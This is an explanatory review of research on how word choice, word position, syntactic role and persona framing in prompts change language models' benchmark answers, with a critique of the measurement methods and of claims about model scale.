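# How word choice, word position and syntactic role in a prompt change a language model's answers, and whether model scale matters

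## How the effect of wording on a model is measured

A language model's prompt is all the text it receives before it answers: the instructions, any worked examples and the question itself. A model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly. Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's answers or scores change when the prompt changes but the task does not. It affects anyone who relies on a single answer. It also affects researchers who compare models on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), because a benchmark score usually comes from only one of many possible wordings. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether larger models are less sensitive, partly because their studies measure sensitivity in different ways.

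### One question in six wordings

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, illustrate the problem with a multiple-choice question: which one of these animals does not lay eggs? The options are A. chickens, B. dogs, C. frogs and D. turtles. In their example a model correctly picks B, then switches to A when the word "Answers" above the options becomes "ANSWERS". Suppose the full prompt opens with the instruction "Give an answer as one letter." Five small edits then look like this:

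| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "Which one of these *creatures* does not lay eggs?" |
| Added adjective | "Give an *accurate* answer as one letter." |
| Moved instruction | The same instruction, now after option D |
| Passive sentence | "By which one of these animals are eggs not laid?" |
| Persona framing | "You are an extremely academic expert," placed before everything else |

The synonym and the adjective are lexical changes, which alter words but keep the sentence structure. The passive is a syntactic change, which alters the structure but keeps most of the words. Moving the instruction changes only its position. Persona framing adds a sentence telling the model to answer as a described person. It also lets us compare the same word in different syntactic roles, or grammatical functions. For example, "academic" can describe the answer wanted ("an academic answer") or the expert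 the model is told to be.

Experimenters usually change the template, the fixed wording and layout into which they insert each question, rather than edit the questions one by one. A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the meaning and the correct answer, but it may not do so. Replacing "animals" with "creatures" is harmless, but adding an instruction to be accurate slightly changes the task, and if the meaning has changed, a different answer may be reasonable.

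### From prompt to answer

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. Models split text differently. Qin and colleagues note that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token. Replacing a word with a synonym therefore changes the series of numbers the model receives, and sometimes the length of the series. The model uses the series to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. To write a longer answer, it adds one token to the series and calculates again.

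For a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, as Ok, Park and Lee (2026) do in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. They can also let the model write freely and check the text. The choice between these methods affects how much sensitivity to wording they find, according to *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025).

Probabilities make it easier to see how a trivial edit can change a model's answer. If a model gives B 41% and A 39%, an edit that shifts two or three points from B to A reverses the choice, but the same shift would not change the answer if B had 95%. Ok and colleagues reordered the answer options without rewording anything, and found that changed answers were concentrated on questions where the two leading options were close in probability. They leave open whether the uncertainty causes the changes.

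It is less clear why wording changes the probabilities. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that models should do better on text that resembles what is common on the internet, because developers train them mainly to predict the next word of internet text. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences in a simple cipher and 11% of improbable ones, although the cipher works the same way on both. The argument doesn't account for later training to follow instructions, which may change how a model handles an unusual request.

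*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) points out that identical requests can produce different outputs even at settings that users expect to be deterministic. Researchers can mistake this variation for an effect of wording if they have no baseline to compare against. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends running the same inputs ten times or more and using the variation as that baseline.

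### What scale means, and what gets mixed up with it

Scale is a model's size, usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the numerical values set in training. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters. Developers tend to release models in families, such as Llama-2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, and the cleanest test of scale compares models of different sizes within one family.

Model families differ in more than size, so comparisons across them don't isolate its effect. Qin and colleagues found that, among 50 open models, sensitivity fell with size within a series. But models with instruction training were also less sensitive than the same models without it. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary models, even with a similar number of active parameters. No family did best overall.

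In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) reworded the prompts of 120 tasks in 26 ways and tested them on five models. Rewording could raise the median performance of Llama 3 8B by up to 5.5%, compared with 2.8% for Llama 3 70B. However, the largest of the five models, the 104B Command R+, was the most sensitive to rewording. Command R+ also comes from a different developer and was trained on different data, and five models are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

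### Four measures on one set of answers

The table holds made-up results for one model on ten questions. A 1 is a right answer and a 0 a wrong one.

| Wording | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Synonym | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Passive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
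| Persona | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The average drop is the accuracy under the original wording minus the mean accuracy under the rewordings. Here the three rewordings average 60%, the same as the original, so the drop is zero, and the model would appear insensitive to wording if this were the only measure reported.

The spread is the accuracy under the best wording minus the accuracy under the worst, here 80 minus 40, or 40 percentage points. Adding wordings can widen the spread but not narrow it, so a study with 300 wordings will tend to report a larger spread than a study with ten. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a wording's score from the mean, is less affected by the number of wordings, and here it is about 14 points.

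A flip is a change of one answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The synonym leaves accuracy at exactly 60%, yet four of the ten answers flip, two in each direction. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of hardware code, sets out the bookkeeping. With *N* questions, *L* answers lost and *G* answers gained,

change in accuracy = (*G* − *L*) / *N*, while share of flips = (*G* + *L*) / *N*.

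Gains and losses cancel in the first formula but add up in the second, so accuracy can rise even when a rewording makes many right answers wrong. In the synonym row, two of the six originally right answers became wrong. Definitions vary a little between studies. Ok and colleagues also count a change from one wrong option to another, which a definition based only on correctness misses.

Worst-case accuracy can be measured in two ways. The first is the accuracy under the worst single wording, here the passive, at 40%. The second counts a question only when the model answers it correctly under every wording, which leaves Q1 to Q3, or 30%. The second figure can never be higher than the first, and it is lower whenever different questions fail under different wordings, which seems to be the normal case. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on four models, compared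 the gap between best and worst wording for single questions with the gap for whole datasets. On average, 54% of the gap for single questions did not show up in the dataset scores.

Some experiments divide the effect among individual words using Shapley values (a word's average contribution to the score over all combinations of the other words tested). Others use a variance decomposition to divide it among sources of variation.

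### Floor and ceiling effects

A change in wording can't lower a score much if the score is already near its minimum, or raise it much if it is near its maximum. These limits are called floor and ceiling effects, and they matter a good deal when testing whether model scale changes the effect of wording.

On a test with four options, guessing scores about 25%, which is effectively the floor. A model that guesses under one wording will guess under the next, so its accuracy barely changes, although its individual answers may change freely. When models write out their answers, the floor is near zero, and a question that a model gets wrong under every wording looks perfectly stable. Sadrieh therefore also reports variation over just the questions that the model solves under at least one wording.

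The ceiling comes from a calculation that Ok and colleagues made for reordered options, and it applies equally to wordings. If a question's answer changes across *K* wordings, at least one of those answers must be wrong. A model with average accuracy *A* gives wrong answers at a rate of 1 − *A*, so the share of questions whose answer changes cannot exceed *K*(1 − *A*). With four wordings, that is at most 20% of the questions at 95% accuracy, while at 60% accuracy there is no limit. The limit does not fully explain why more accurate models change fewer answers, because in their data on 41 models and 12 benchmarks this happened even where the calculation set no limit.

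Larger models usually score higher, so on a given benchmark the smallest model may score near the minimum and the largest near the maximum. Rewording the prompt may then appear to affect a middle-sized model more than either of them. The difficulty of the questions alone could produce this pattern.

### Early answers to the scale question

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, ran the first controlled study of grammar and word choice in instructions. They wrote 550 prompts by hand and varied one property at a time: mood (question, order or statement), tense, active or passive voice, modal verb, or choice of synonym. They tested five models on 500 items from each of six datasets. No sentence structure consistently scored highest, and passive prompts sometimes scored higher than active ones. Rare synonyms often did better than common ones. When the instruction-trained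 OPT-IML 30B judged film reviews, it scored 88.8% with the word "review" in the prompt and 93.1% with "commentary". Accuracy did not consistently rise with the probability of the prompt's text, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of McCoy and colleagues' account.

In the most striking comparison of model sizes, changing "must" to "might" in a question about the sentiment of film reviews lowered OPT 30B's accuracy by 17 points (82.9% to 66.0%) and OPT 1.3B's by about 8. OPT-IML 30B, which has the same number of parameters as OPT 30B, lost nothing, but its instruction training had included that dataset. The example is also strained, because "Must you find this movie review positive?" is odd English and arguably a different question from the version with "might". On a set of four-option science questions, OPT 1.3B averaged between 27% and 29% for every type of wording, close to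 guessing, while OPT 30B ranged from 28% to 37%. The smaller model looks more robust to wording there mainly because it could hardly do the task.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept the wording of prompts fixed and varied only their formatting (colons, spaces, line breaks, capitals and numbering style). Across 53 tasks with ten formats each, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for Llama-2-13B, was 76. On one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

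Larger models were also sensitive to format. Across 320 formats, Llama-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and GPT-3.5 had one of 6.4. The 17.1 doesn't show that sensitivity grows with size, because the earlier figure of 7.5 came from a search of only 10 formats. The two larger models can't be compared with each other either, because the researchers had to score them by different methods. The study does show that the spread was still large at 70B and that a single format is a poor basis for ranking model sizes. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the order reversed by at least as much under another format about 14% of the time.

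Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, paraphrased whole user requests ten times each and had people check the paraphrases. They scored responses by win rate, the estimated probability that a model's response beats one from GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo itself as the judge. They recorded the scores for each request's best and worst wordings, then averaged each set across requests.

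| Model | Average win rate | Worst wording | Best wording | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 13.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 15.6 |

Cao and colleagues concluded from the last column that scaling up does not improve robustness. But the rise in that column from 7B to 70B is small, and the 7B model's scores were closer to the lowest possible score. The worst-wording score nearly doubled, which suggests the opposite conclusion. The standard deviation divided by the average win rate also fell, from 0.68 to 0.53. Standard deviations differed more between model families than between Llama-2 sizes, ranging from 13.3 to 19.1 across three 7B models from different developers.

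Later work has not settled whether larger models are less sensitive to how a prompt is written. In models that read images as well as text, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that variation across prompt formats shrank from 7.1 to 2.6 points between the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but grew from 3.9 to 5.9 points in Gemma-3. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested two families of image-and-text models that grade how well a task was carried out, and found that sensitivity to paraphrased instructions tended to rise with size in both.

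In Sadrieh's thesis, two measures of sensitivity to wording gave opposite results about the effect of scale in the Qwen family. Between the small and the 8B versions, the spread between the best and worst template widened, but the variation within single solvable questions fell sharply. In the Llama family, the spread narrowed and the variation also fell sharply. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of size, because Sadrieh retrained all the parameters of the small models but only a small added set in the large ones.

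## One hundred adjectives tested on five models

Leidinger and colleagues compared a few hand-picked synonyms. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, tried to measure how much including each of 100 adjectives in the instructions changes a model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The list includes adjectives a user might try, such as "accurate" and "clear", as well as unlikely choices such as "zany" and "pessimistic".

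Malmqvist took five questions from each subject, 285 in all. For each question, a script built 200 prompts, which makes 57,000 prompts per model and 285,000 across the five models. Each prompt put a direct command before the question, in effect "be academic", with a different combination of the adjectives. The script then recorded whether the model answered correctly.

The five models, all released in 2024 and 2025, are OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4o-mini, Microsoft's phi-3, Meta's llama-3-70b and DeepSeek's deepseek-r1. Both o3 and deepseek-r1 reason step by step before they answer, while the other three normally answer directly. Phi-3 is the smallest of the open models, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two. No two of the five are different sizes of the same model, so the main experiment cannot isolate the effect of scale.

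### Dividing a score among words

An adjective has no single effect on a score, because its effect depends on which other words are present. Suppose a model's accuracy with two adjectives, *a* and *b*, looks like this:

| Adjectives in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| *a* only | 0.72 |
| *b* only | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.65 |

Adding *a* to the bare prompt gains 0.02, but adding it to a prompt that already contains *b* loses 0.04. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings, averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. Two words have two possible orders, so *a* scores (0.02 − 0.04) / 2 = −0.01, which makes it slightly harmful even though it helps when used alone. Adding *b* changes the result by −0.01 on the bare prompt and by −0.07 after *a*, an average of −0.04. The two values add up to −0.05, the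 difference between the prompt with both words and the prompt with neither.

For *d* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

φ(*i*) = (1/*d*) × Σ [*v*(*S* + *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*d* − 1, |*S*|).

The sum runs over every combination *S* of the other words. *v*(*S*) is the accuracy with that combination in the prompt, |*S*| is the number of words in it, and C(*d* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of combinations of that size. The formula averages the gain from adding the word to combinations of each size, from no words to all the other words, and then averages those averages.

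Shapley values divide up a total fairly, but they may not show what happens when one word is added to a particular prompt, which is usually what a user wants to know. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) used Shapley values to study how models choose between products, and pointed out that they average over many prompts that no researcher wrote. The paper therefore also reported the effect of adding each word alone and the effect of removing it from the finished prompt. These measures can differ a lot. When a model chose between two flights, removing a price or a travel time from the complete question moved the answer by several times that item's Shapley value.

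Another of Mohammadi's tests added the word "only" before a flight's price ("costs only $200") in 1,024 slightly different versions of the same question. One model became more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and the word made no difference in the other 248. The average effect would therefore be a poor guide to the effect in any one version.

### Two hundred combinations instead of 2^100

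One hundred adjectives have 2^100 possible combinations, or about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too many to calculate the Shapley values directly. Malmqvist instead used KernelSHAP, which estimates them with a regression. The regression models the score as a starting value plus a fixed contribution from each word present, and finds the contributions that best fit the observed scores. In reality, a word's contribution depends on which other words are present. But as *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) explains, the best-fitting contributions are still exactly the Shapley values if the regression includes every combination and gives each one a particular weight.

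In the two-adjective example, the method holds the scores for the empty and full prompts fixed, so the two contributions must add up to −0.05. The single-word prompts alone would give +0.02 for *a* and −0.01 for *b*, a total of +0.01, which is 0.06 too high. Both single-word prompts have equal weight, so the best fit subtracts 0.03 from each contribution, giving −0.01 and −0.04, as before.

With 100 words there are too many combinations to test, so the regression uses a sample. The standard weights favour combinations that contain very few words or nearly all of them. Covert and Lee show that each word then appears in half of the sampled prompts, so a prompt contains 50 of the 100 adjectives on average. If Malmqvist's script sampled this way, more than a quarter of the prompts contained over 90 adjectives and a similar number contained fewer than ten. A given adjective would have appeared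 alone only about once in every five questions. Most of the data would then show the effect of "zany" alongside dozens of other adjectives, many of which contradict one another. Real prompts don't look like this. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use by changing one word at a time, replacing "helpful" in "You are a very helpful AI assistant" with "useful", "smart" or "friendly".

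The number of samples is also low. Malmqvist used 200 per question. The documentation of SHAP, the software library that provides KernelSHAP, gives a default of 2,048 plus two for each feature, which is 2,248 for 100 adjectives. Even the default doesn't guarantee accuracy. Covert and Lee note that the original method was published without guidance on how many samples are enough or a way to estimate its uncertainty. They found that the variance of the estimates falls in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so going from 200 to 2,248 would cut the typical error to about 30% of what it was. They also suggest pairing each sampled combination of words with its opposite, which contains only the words missing from the first. In their tests, this reduced the number of samples needed about ninefold on average.

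Mohammadi needed tens of thousands of evaluations to divide up a single prompt of about 50 words, even though each evaluation gave an exact probability, which carries more information than a right or wrong answer. Malmqvist calls 200 combinations a practical compromise that is enough to detect large effects, and accepts noisier estimates for words with middling effects.

### Power words, families and a second benchmark

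Malmqvist ranks words by impact, the average size of a word's Shapley value across questions, ignoring its sign. A word that helps on some questions and hurts on others can therefore have a high impact but almost no effect on the overall score. The main conclusion, based on the highest-ranked words' share of total impact, is that a few "power words" have disproportionate influence on each model. The table also gives the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when all words have equal impact, to nearly 1, when one word has all of it.

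| Measure | If all words were equal | phi-3 on MMLU | phi-3 on ARC-Challenge | llama-3-70b on MMLU | llama-3-70b on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 5 words | 5.0% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 16.2% | 7.7% |
| Share of the top 10 | 10.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 28.9% | 14.2% |
| Share of the top 20 | 20.0% | 24.7% | 24.8% | 45.7% | 26.6% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.084 | 0.089 | 0.390 | 0.127 |

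As a check, Malmqvist also used ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. The figures only weakly support Malmqvist's conclusion that impact is concentrated in a few words in language models generally, regardless of the task. For phi-3, the top ten of the 100 words account for 13% of the impact, barely more than the 10% they would have if every word had equal impact. For Llama-3-70b, impact is concentrated on MMLU, but the top ten words' share is half as large on ARC-Challenge.

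Malmqvist correlated the models' rankings of the 100 words. A rank correlation of 1 means two models put the words in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Correlations between models from different developers were near zero. O3 and gpt-4o-mini correlated at 0.44, which Malmqvist calls a family effect and attributes to shared training. With 100 words, a correlation that high is very unlikely to occur by chance. But it comes from only one pair of models, and the ARC-Challenge check gives weaker support. The 8B and 70B versions of llama-3, which appear to have much more in common than o3 and gpt-4o-mini, correlated at 0.18 in that check, and the probability of a result at least that strong by chance was 7%. Malmqvist suggests that the gap in size between the two Llama models explains the lower correlation. That may be right, but one pair of sizes and 50 questions are too little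 evidence to test it.

Impact ignores direction, so a word can have a similar impact on two models while raising accuracy in one and lowering it in the other. "Academic" and "honest" were both associated with higher accuracy in o3 and lower accuracy in gpt-4o-mini. Malmqvist also found that, in both OpenAI models, "active" and "plain" tended to hurt on questions where "academic" helped. Malmqvist proposes that both models learned the same contrast between academic and plain language, and that later training taught o3 to do better with academic language and gpt-4o-mini with plain language.

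The word rankings from MMLU did not carry over to ARC-Challenge. The correlation between a model's rankings on the two benchmarks was 0.002 for Phi-3 and 0.019 for llama-3-70b. For each model, only one of the ten most influential words on MMLU was also in the top ten on ARC-Challenge, which is the average overlap between two lists of ten drawn at random from the same 100 words.

Malmqvist takes this to mean that the influential words depend on the task. An equally simple explanation is that the rankings are mostly noise. If so, they would also fail to match when the same benchmark was run twice. Malmqvist also ran ARC-Challenge on compressed copies of the models, which store their parameters with less precision, so the two runs differed in more than their questions.

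### How much noise is in the ranking

Two hundred right-or-wrong outcomes are few for estimating 100 effects. If a model gets a question right half the time regardless of the adjectives, a regression on 200 outcomes will typically misestimate each word's contribution by 0.10 to 0.16, depending on how the script samples the combinations. An adjective with no effect may therefore appear to raise or lower the chance of a right answer on that question by 10 percentage points or more. The error is smaller on questions where the answer rarely changes, and zero where it never does.

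Malmqvist's published code includes an optional clean-up script for estimates larger than 1,000, which is another sign of trouble. A true Shapley value must lie between −1 and 1 here, because a word can at most turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Estimates in the thousands usually mean that the sampled combinations contain too little information to separate the words' effects. It is unclear how often this happened or how much it affected the published rankings.

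Averaging the signed estimates over 285 questions removes much of the ordinary noise, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Even if every question were as unstable as the one above, the error in a word's average effect would be only 0.006 to 0.01. But impact is an average of absolute values, so the errors don't cancel. On the unstable question, a word with no effect would have an expected impact of about 0.08 to 0.13. A ranking by impact can therefore largely reflect errors, even when the average effects are fairly accurate.

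Even if none of the 100 adjectives had any effect, some would come out on top by chance, and the ten highest in the table of shares would have more than 10% of the total. Their share would be about 11% if the noise were equal on all 285 questions, and closer to 12% if only a fifth of the questions were unstable. With the 50 questions of the ARC-Challenge check, the same two assumptions give about 12% and 14%. These are rough calculations, and uneven noise would push the figures higher. Both ARC-Challenge results (13.1% and 14.2%) are about what chance could produce, and phi-3's 13.0% on MMLU is not far above it. Llama-3-70b's 28.9% on MMLU is too high to be explained by chance, though a few extreme estimates of the kind that the clean-up script targets could have contributed.

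Malmqvist ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether a set of values is centred on zero, on each of the ten most influential words for each model. All 50 tests gave a p-value below 0.001. However, Malmqvist seems to have used the same data to choose the words and to test them. Picking the ten largest of 100 noisy estimates and then testing them on the same questions makes significant results much more likely. A fair test would choose the words using half of the questions and test them on the other half.

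A more basic problem may be that the test uses absolute values. The guide to the code describes a related test of whether a word's "impact" is greater than zero. If "impact" there means the absolute value, as it does in the rankings, every word would pass, including words that do nothing. Some of the effects are so small that it would be odd for all 50 words to pass a strict test of signed effects.

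The ranking can't be pure noise for every model, because two unrelated sets of errors would not correlate at 0.44. o3 and gpt-4o-mini may have shared some errors because they received the same sampled combinations, but then the other models would probably have shared them too. I put more weight on this correlation than on the significance tests. Malmqvist's supplementary files include values for individual questions, so other researchers could rank the words separately on two halves of the MMLU questions and compare the rankings. That would show whether the zero correlation with ARC-Challenge is due to the task or to noise.

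### The effects that stand out

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence about individual words. For each model, Malmqvist kept only the five most influential adjectives and sampled 100 combinations per question. Five words have 32 combinations, so the sample can cover most of them, and no prompt contains more than five adjectives. Malmqvist mainly tested the effect of moving the words elsewhere in the prompt or using them to describe an expert, but also retested them in their original position.

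| Model | Average effects in the original position |
|---|---|
| o3 | zany +0.002, active +0.001, plain −0.001, advanced −0.001, bold 0.000 |
| gpt-4o-mini | bold +0.008, sarcastic −0.008, active −0.006 (three of five) |
| phi-3 | vague −0.073, pessimistic −0.052, long −0.037, imaginative −0.026, primary +0.018 |
| llama-3-70b | advanced +0.083, sarcastic −0.072, descriptive −0.043, linear +0.037, complex −0.024 |
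| deepseek-r1 | zany −0.253, instructive −0.067, clear +0.014, accurate +0.010, advanced −0.005 |

By the same rough calculation as before, noise could account for an average effect of about 0.006 at most in a typical case. Several effects in the three open models are far larger. An instruction to be zany lowered deepseek-r1's score by 25 percentage points, and "vague" lowered phi-3's by about seven. The words were still selected from the main experiment, apparently with the same 285 questions, so the numbers may be somewhat inflated. But errors from the first set of prompts would not simply repeat in a new set.

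The losses mostly make sense. A model that follows an instruction to be vague or sarcastic may well give a worse exam answer, but it is arguably doing what it was told, since the instruction changed the task. It may also give a right answer that the scoring script fails to recognise, for example if a zany reply never clearly states an option letter. Malmqvist measured only whether the final answer was scored as correct, so the results don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones the script couldn't read.

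There is much less to explain for the OpenAI models. None of o3's five most influential words changed its average accuracy by more than 0.2 points, so either they help on some questions and hurt about equally on others, or they do almost nothing. The results also fit poorly with the explanation based on academic and plain language. If gpt-4o-mini does better with "active" and o3 does worse, gpt-4o-mini should have a positive value and o3 a negative one, but the follow-up found the opposite (−0.006 for gpt-4o-mini and +0.001 for o3). Both numbers are so small that I wouldn't read anything into their signs, but the same applies to the original reversal.

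"Advanced" is among the top five adjectives for o3, llama-3-70b and deepseek-r1. It raised llama-3-70b's accuracy by more than eight points and changed the other two by half a point or less. So the advice to test a wording on the model that will use it is sound, even if most of the 100-word ranking is unreliable. The near-zero correlations between developers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because noisy rankings would produce them even if the models responded to the words the same way.

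The adjectives' effects don't increase or decrease steadily with model size in this data. Phi-3 had several clear effects, llama-3-70b had effects of similar magnitude, and deepseek-r1, the largest of the open models, had the largest single effect. The small effects in o3 could be due to a ceiling effect or to its reasoning before it answers, although deepseek-r1 also reasons and was the least stable of the five models. Malmqvist's claim that larger models combine adjectives in more complex ways is based on a separate experiment.

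### More specific and less specific words

In *Prompt Engineering*, a master's thesis at the University of Göttingen, Schreiter (2024) varied how specific the words in questions were. Schreiter reasoned that specialists prefer precise words, so models might answer better if a prompt used "sepsis" instead of "infection". Schreiter replaced nouns, verbs or adjectives with alternatives of low, intermediate or high specificity, changing 33%, 67% or 100% of the replaceable words. The alternatives came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with general terms above more specific ones. A noun or verb counts as more specific if it is lower in this hierarchy and has fewer meanings.

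The four models were Flan-T5-XL (3B), Granite-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Large 2 (123B). They answered questions from MMLU, GPQA (very hard science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Schreiter then correlated accuracy with the average specificity of the prompts, separately for each model, benchmark and type of word.

After excluding questions with too few replaceable adjectives, Schreiter had only 145 left from MMLU, 23 from GPQA and four from GSM8K, and rightly declined to draw a conclusion about adjectives. Adjectives are also harder to grade because WordNet does not arrange them in a hierarchy. Schreiter devised a formula based on how many synonyms, antonyms and senses an adjective has, but its rankings agreed only moderately with GPT-4o's, and the two were negatively correlated for 32 of 91 questions.

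Of the 24 correlations for nouns and verbs, five were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so finding five suggests a real relationship. All five were negative, meaning that more specific wording went with lower accuracy, and four involved verbs. Schreiter concluded that specificity generally makes little difference, apart from verbs in reasoning tasks. On GSM8K, the correlations for verbs, each based on only ten average scores, were −0.89 for Llama-3.1-70B, −0.87 for Mistral-Large 2 and −0.78 for Flan-T5-XL.

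The effect may have little to do with specificity. Many of the replacements are not true synonyms. The thesis illustrates its scoring by changing "dog" to "poodle", which can alter the facts of a question. Schreiter used Llama-3.1-70B to pick each word's sense in context, and it matched human judgements 79% of the time in a test, so a fair number of words probably received a replacement for the wrong sense. The largest fall in accuracy that Schreiter reports for nouns, 0.154 for Mistral-Large 2, came when *less* specific words replaced all the replaceable nouns. If both more general and more specific replacements lower accuracy, the most likely cause is that replacing words damages the question.

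Schreiter also reports an optimal range of specificity for each model, based on where the number of correct answers to the original questions was highest. But this number will tend to peak wherever there are the most questions. Finding the best level of specificity would require the share of questions answered correctly at each level.

Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Large 2 lost more accuracy than the smaller Granite-13B and Flan-T5-XL when specific nouns replaced the originals. This doesn't show that sensitivity grows with scale, because the larger models started with higher accuracy and so could fall further. On the original GSM8K problems they scored 97% and 95%, well above the smaller models, whose GSM8K scores hardly moved when the nouns changed. The four models also come from four developers, so even without this floor effect the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of size.

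## The same words at another place or in another role

In the follow-up with each model's five most influential adjectives, Malmqvist also changed where the adjectives stood and what they described. The first kind of prompt opened with an instruction to be, for example, sarcastic, as in the main experiment. The second put the same instruction at the end, after the question and answer options. The third, persona framing, told the model to "adopt the persona of an extremely {adjective} expert". The table gives selected Shapley values for each kind of prompt, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

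| Model | Adjective | Opening instruction | After the question | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | active | −0.006 | −0.002 | +0.006 |
| phi-3 | long | −0.037 | −0.138 | +0.008 |
| phi-3 | imaginative | −0.026 | −0.060 | +0.013 |
| llama-3-70b | sarcastic | −0.072 | −0.255 | −0.136 |
| llama-3-70b | complex | −0.024 | −0.099 | +0.021 |
| llama-3-70b | advanced | +0.083 | +0.014 | +0.027 |
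| deepseek-r1 | advanced | −0.005 | −0.039 | +0.049 |
| deepseek-r1 | zany | −0.253 | −0.230 | −0.118 |

### Late adjectives have larger effects

Moving the instruction to the end made the effect larger, whether good or bad, in 18 of the 25 combinations of model and adjective. Most of the effects in the OpenAI models are too small to distinguish from noise in either position. In the three open models, 12 of 15 effects grew, and the average size rose from 4.1 to 6.9 points in phi-3, from 5.2 to 11.2 in llama-3-70b and from 7.0 to 12.6 in deepseek-r1. Malmqvist chose these words for their strength in the opening position, which should have favored larger effects there.

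The five adjectives' Shapley values add up to their combined effect on accuracy. If the estimates are accurate, the adjectives lower llama-3-70b's accuracy by about 2 percentage points at the start of the prompt (a sum of −0.02) and by about 41 at the end, after the question (−0.41). The effect at the start is small because the gains from "advanced" and "linear" nearly cancel the losses from the other three words.

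Some of that loss may again come from correct answers in a format the script couldn't read. If so, the late instruction would still have affected the reply more, but it wouldn't have made the model worse at answering the questions.

### Most of the persona reversals are tiny

Malmqvist reports that the persona framing reversed the direction of the effect in nine of the 25 combinations, although the results table shows ten. Six of the ten are in the OpenAI models, and all the values involved are below one percentage point. The largest of these six reversals is for "active" in gpt-4o-mini, from −0.6 to +0.6 points. By the rough calculation in the previous section, noise alone can produce an average effect of about 0.6 points, so most of these words could have had either sign by chance. Moving the instruction to the end also reversed four signs, all in the OpenAI models.

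The four reversals in the open models are harder to dismiss because the values moved by about four to five points. But only for "imaginative" in phi-3 and "complex" in llama-3-70b were both values more than one point from zero. For "long" in phi-3, the harm disappeared, but it's less clear that a benefit replaced it. "Advanced" had almost no effect on deepseek-r1 as an opening instruction and helped by about five points in the persona.

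Malmqvist also concludes that personas weaken the effects of adjectives. The effects shrank in 14 of 25 cases, grew in eight and stayed the same size in three. All five effects shrank in phi-3, but in llama-3-70b the average effect was slightly larger with the persona than with the opening instruction.

The opening and late instructions differ only in position, but the persona prompt changes several things at once. Its adjective describes a person instead of the answer, and it adds the words "extremely" and "expert". Some of the resulting phrases, such as "extremely long expert", hardly make sense, so it's no surprise that "long" lost its effect. If the persona prompt mentions an expert even when it contains no adjective, the effect of "expert" alone cancels out of the Shapley values. But "expert" could still soften a word like "imaginative", because an imaginative expert is presumably still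 trying to be right.

Separating these causes would take at least five prompts: a command and a persona, each placed before and after the question, and one with a plain "expert". *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers part of this. Every prompt ended by giving the model a role suited to the task, and only the adjective varied, as in "You are a world-class essayist" and "You are a skilled essayist". The "world-class" version won 61.2% of quality comparisons. The preference was strong for essays (74.4%), but for translations (54.4%) and technical incident reports (55.1%) the margin of error included 50%. An adjective can therefore matter when its place and role stay fixed. However, the experiment measured how good the writing seemed, and a more impressive essay may contain just as many errors.

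### Whether an expert persona makes answers more accurate

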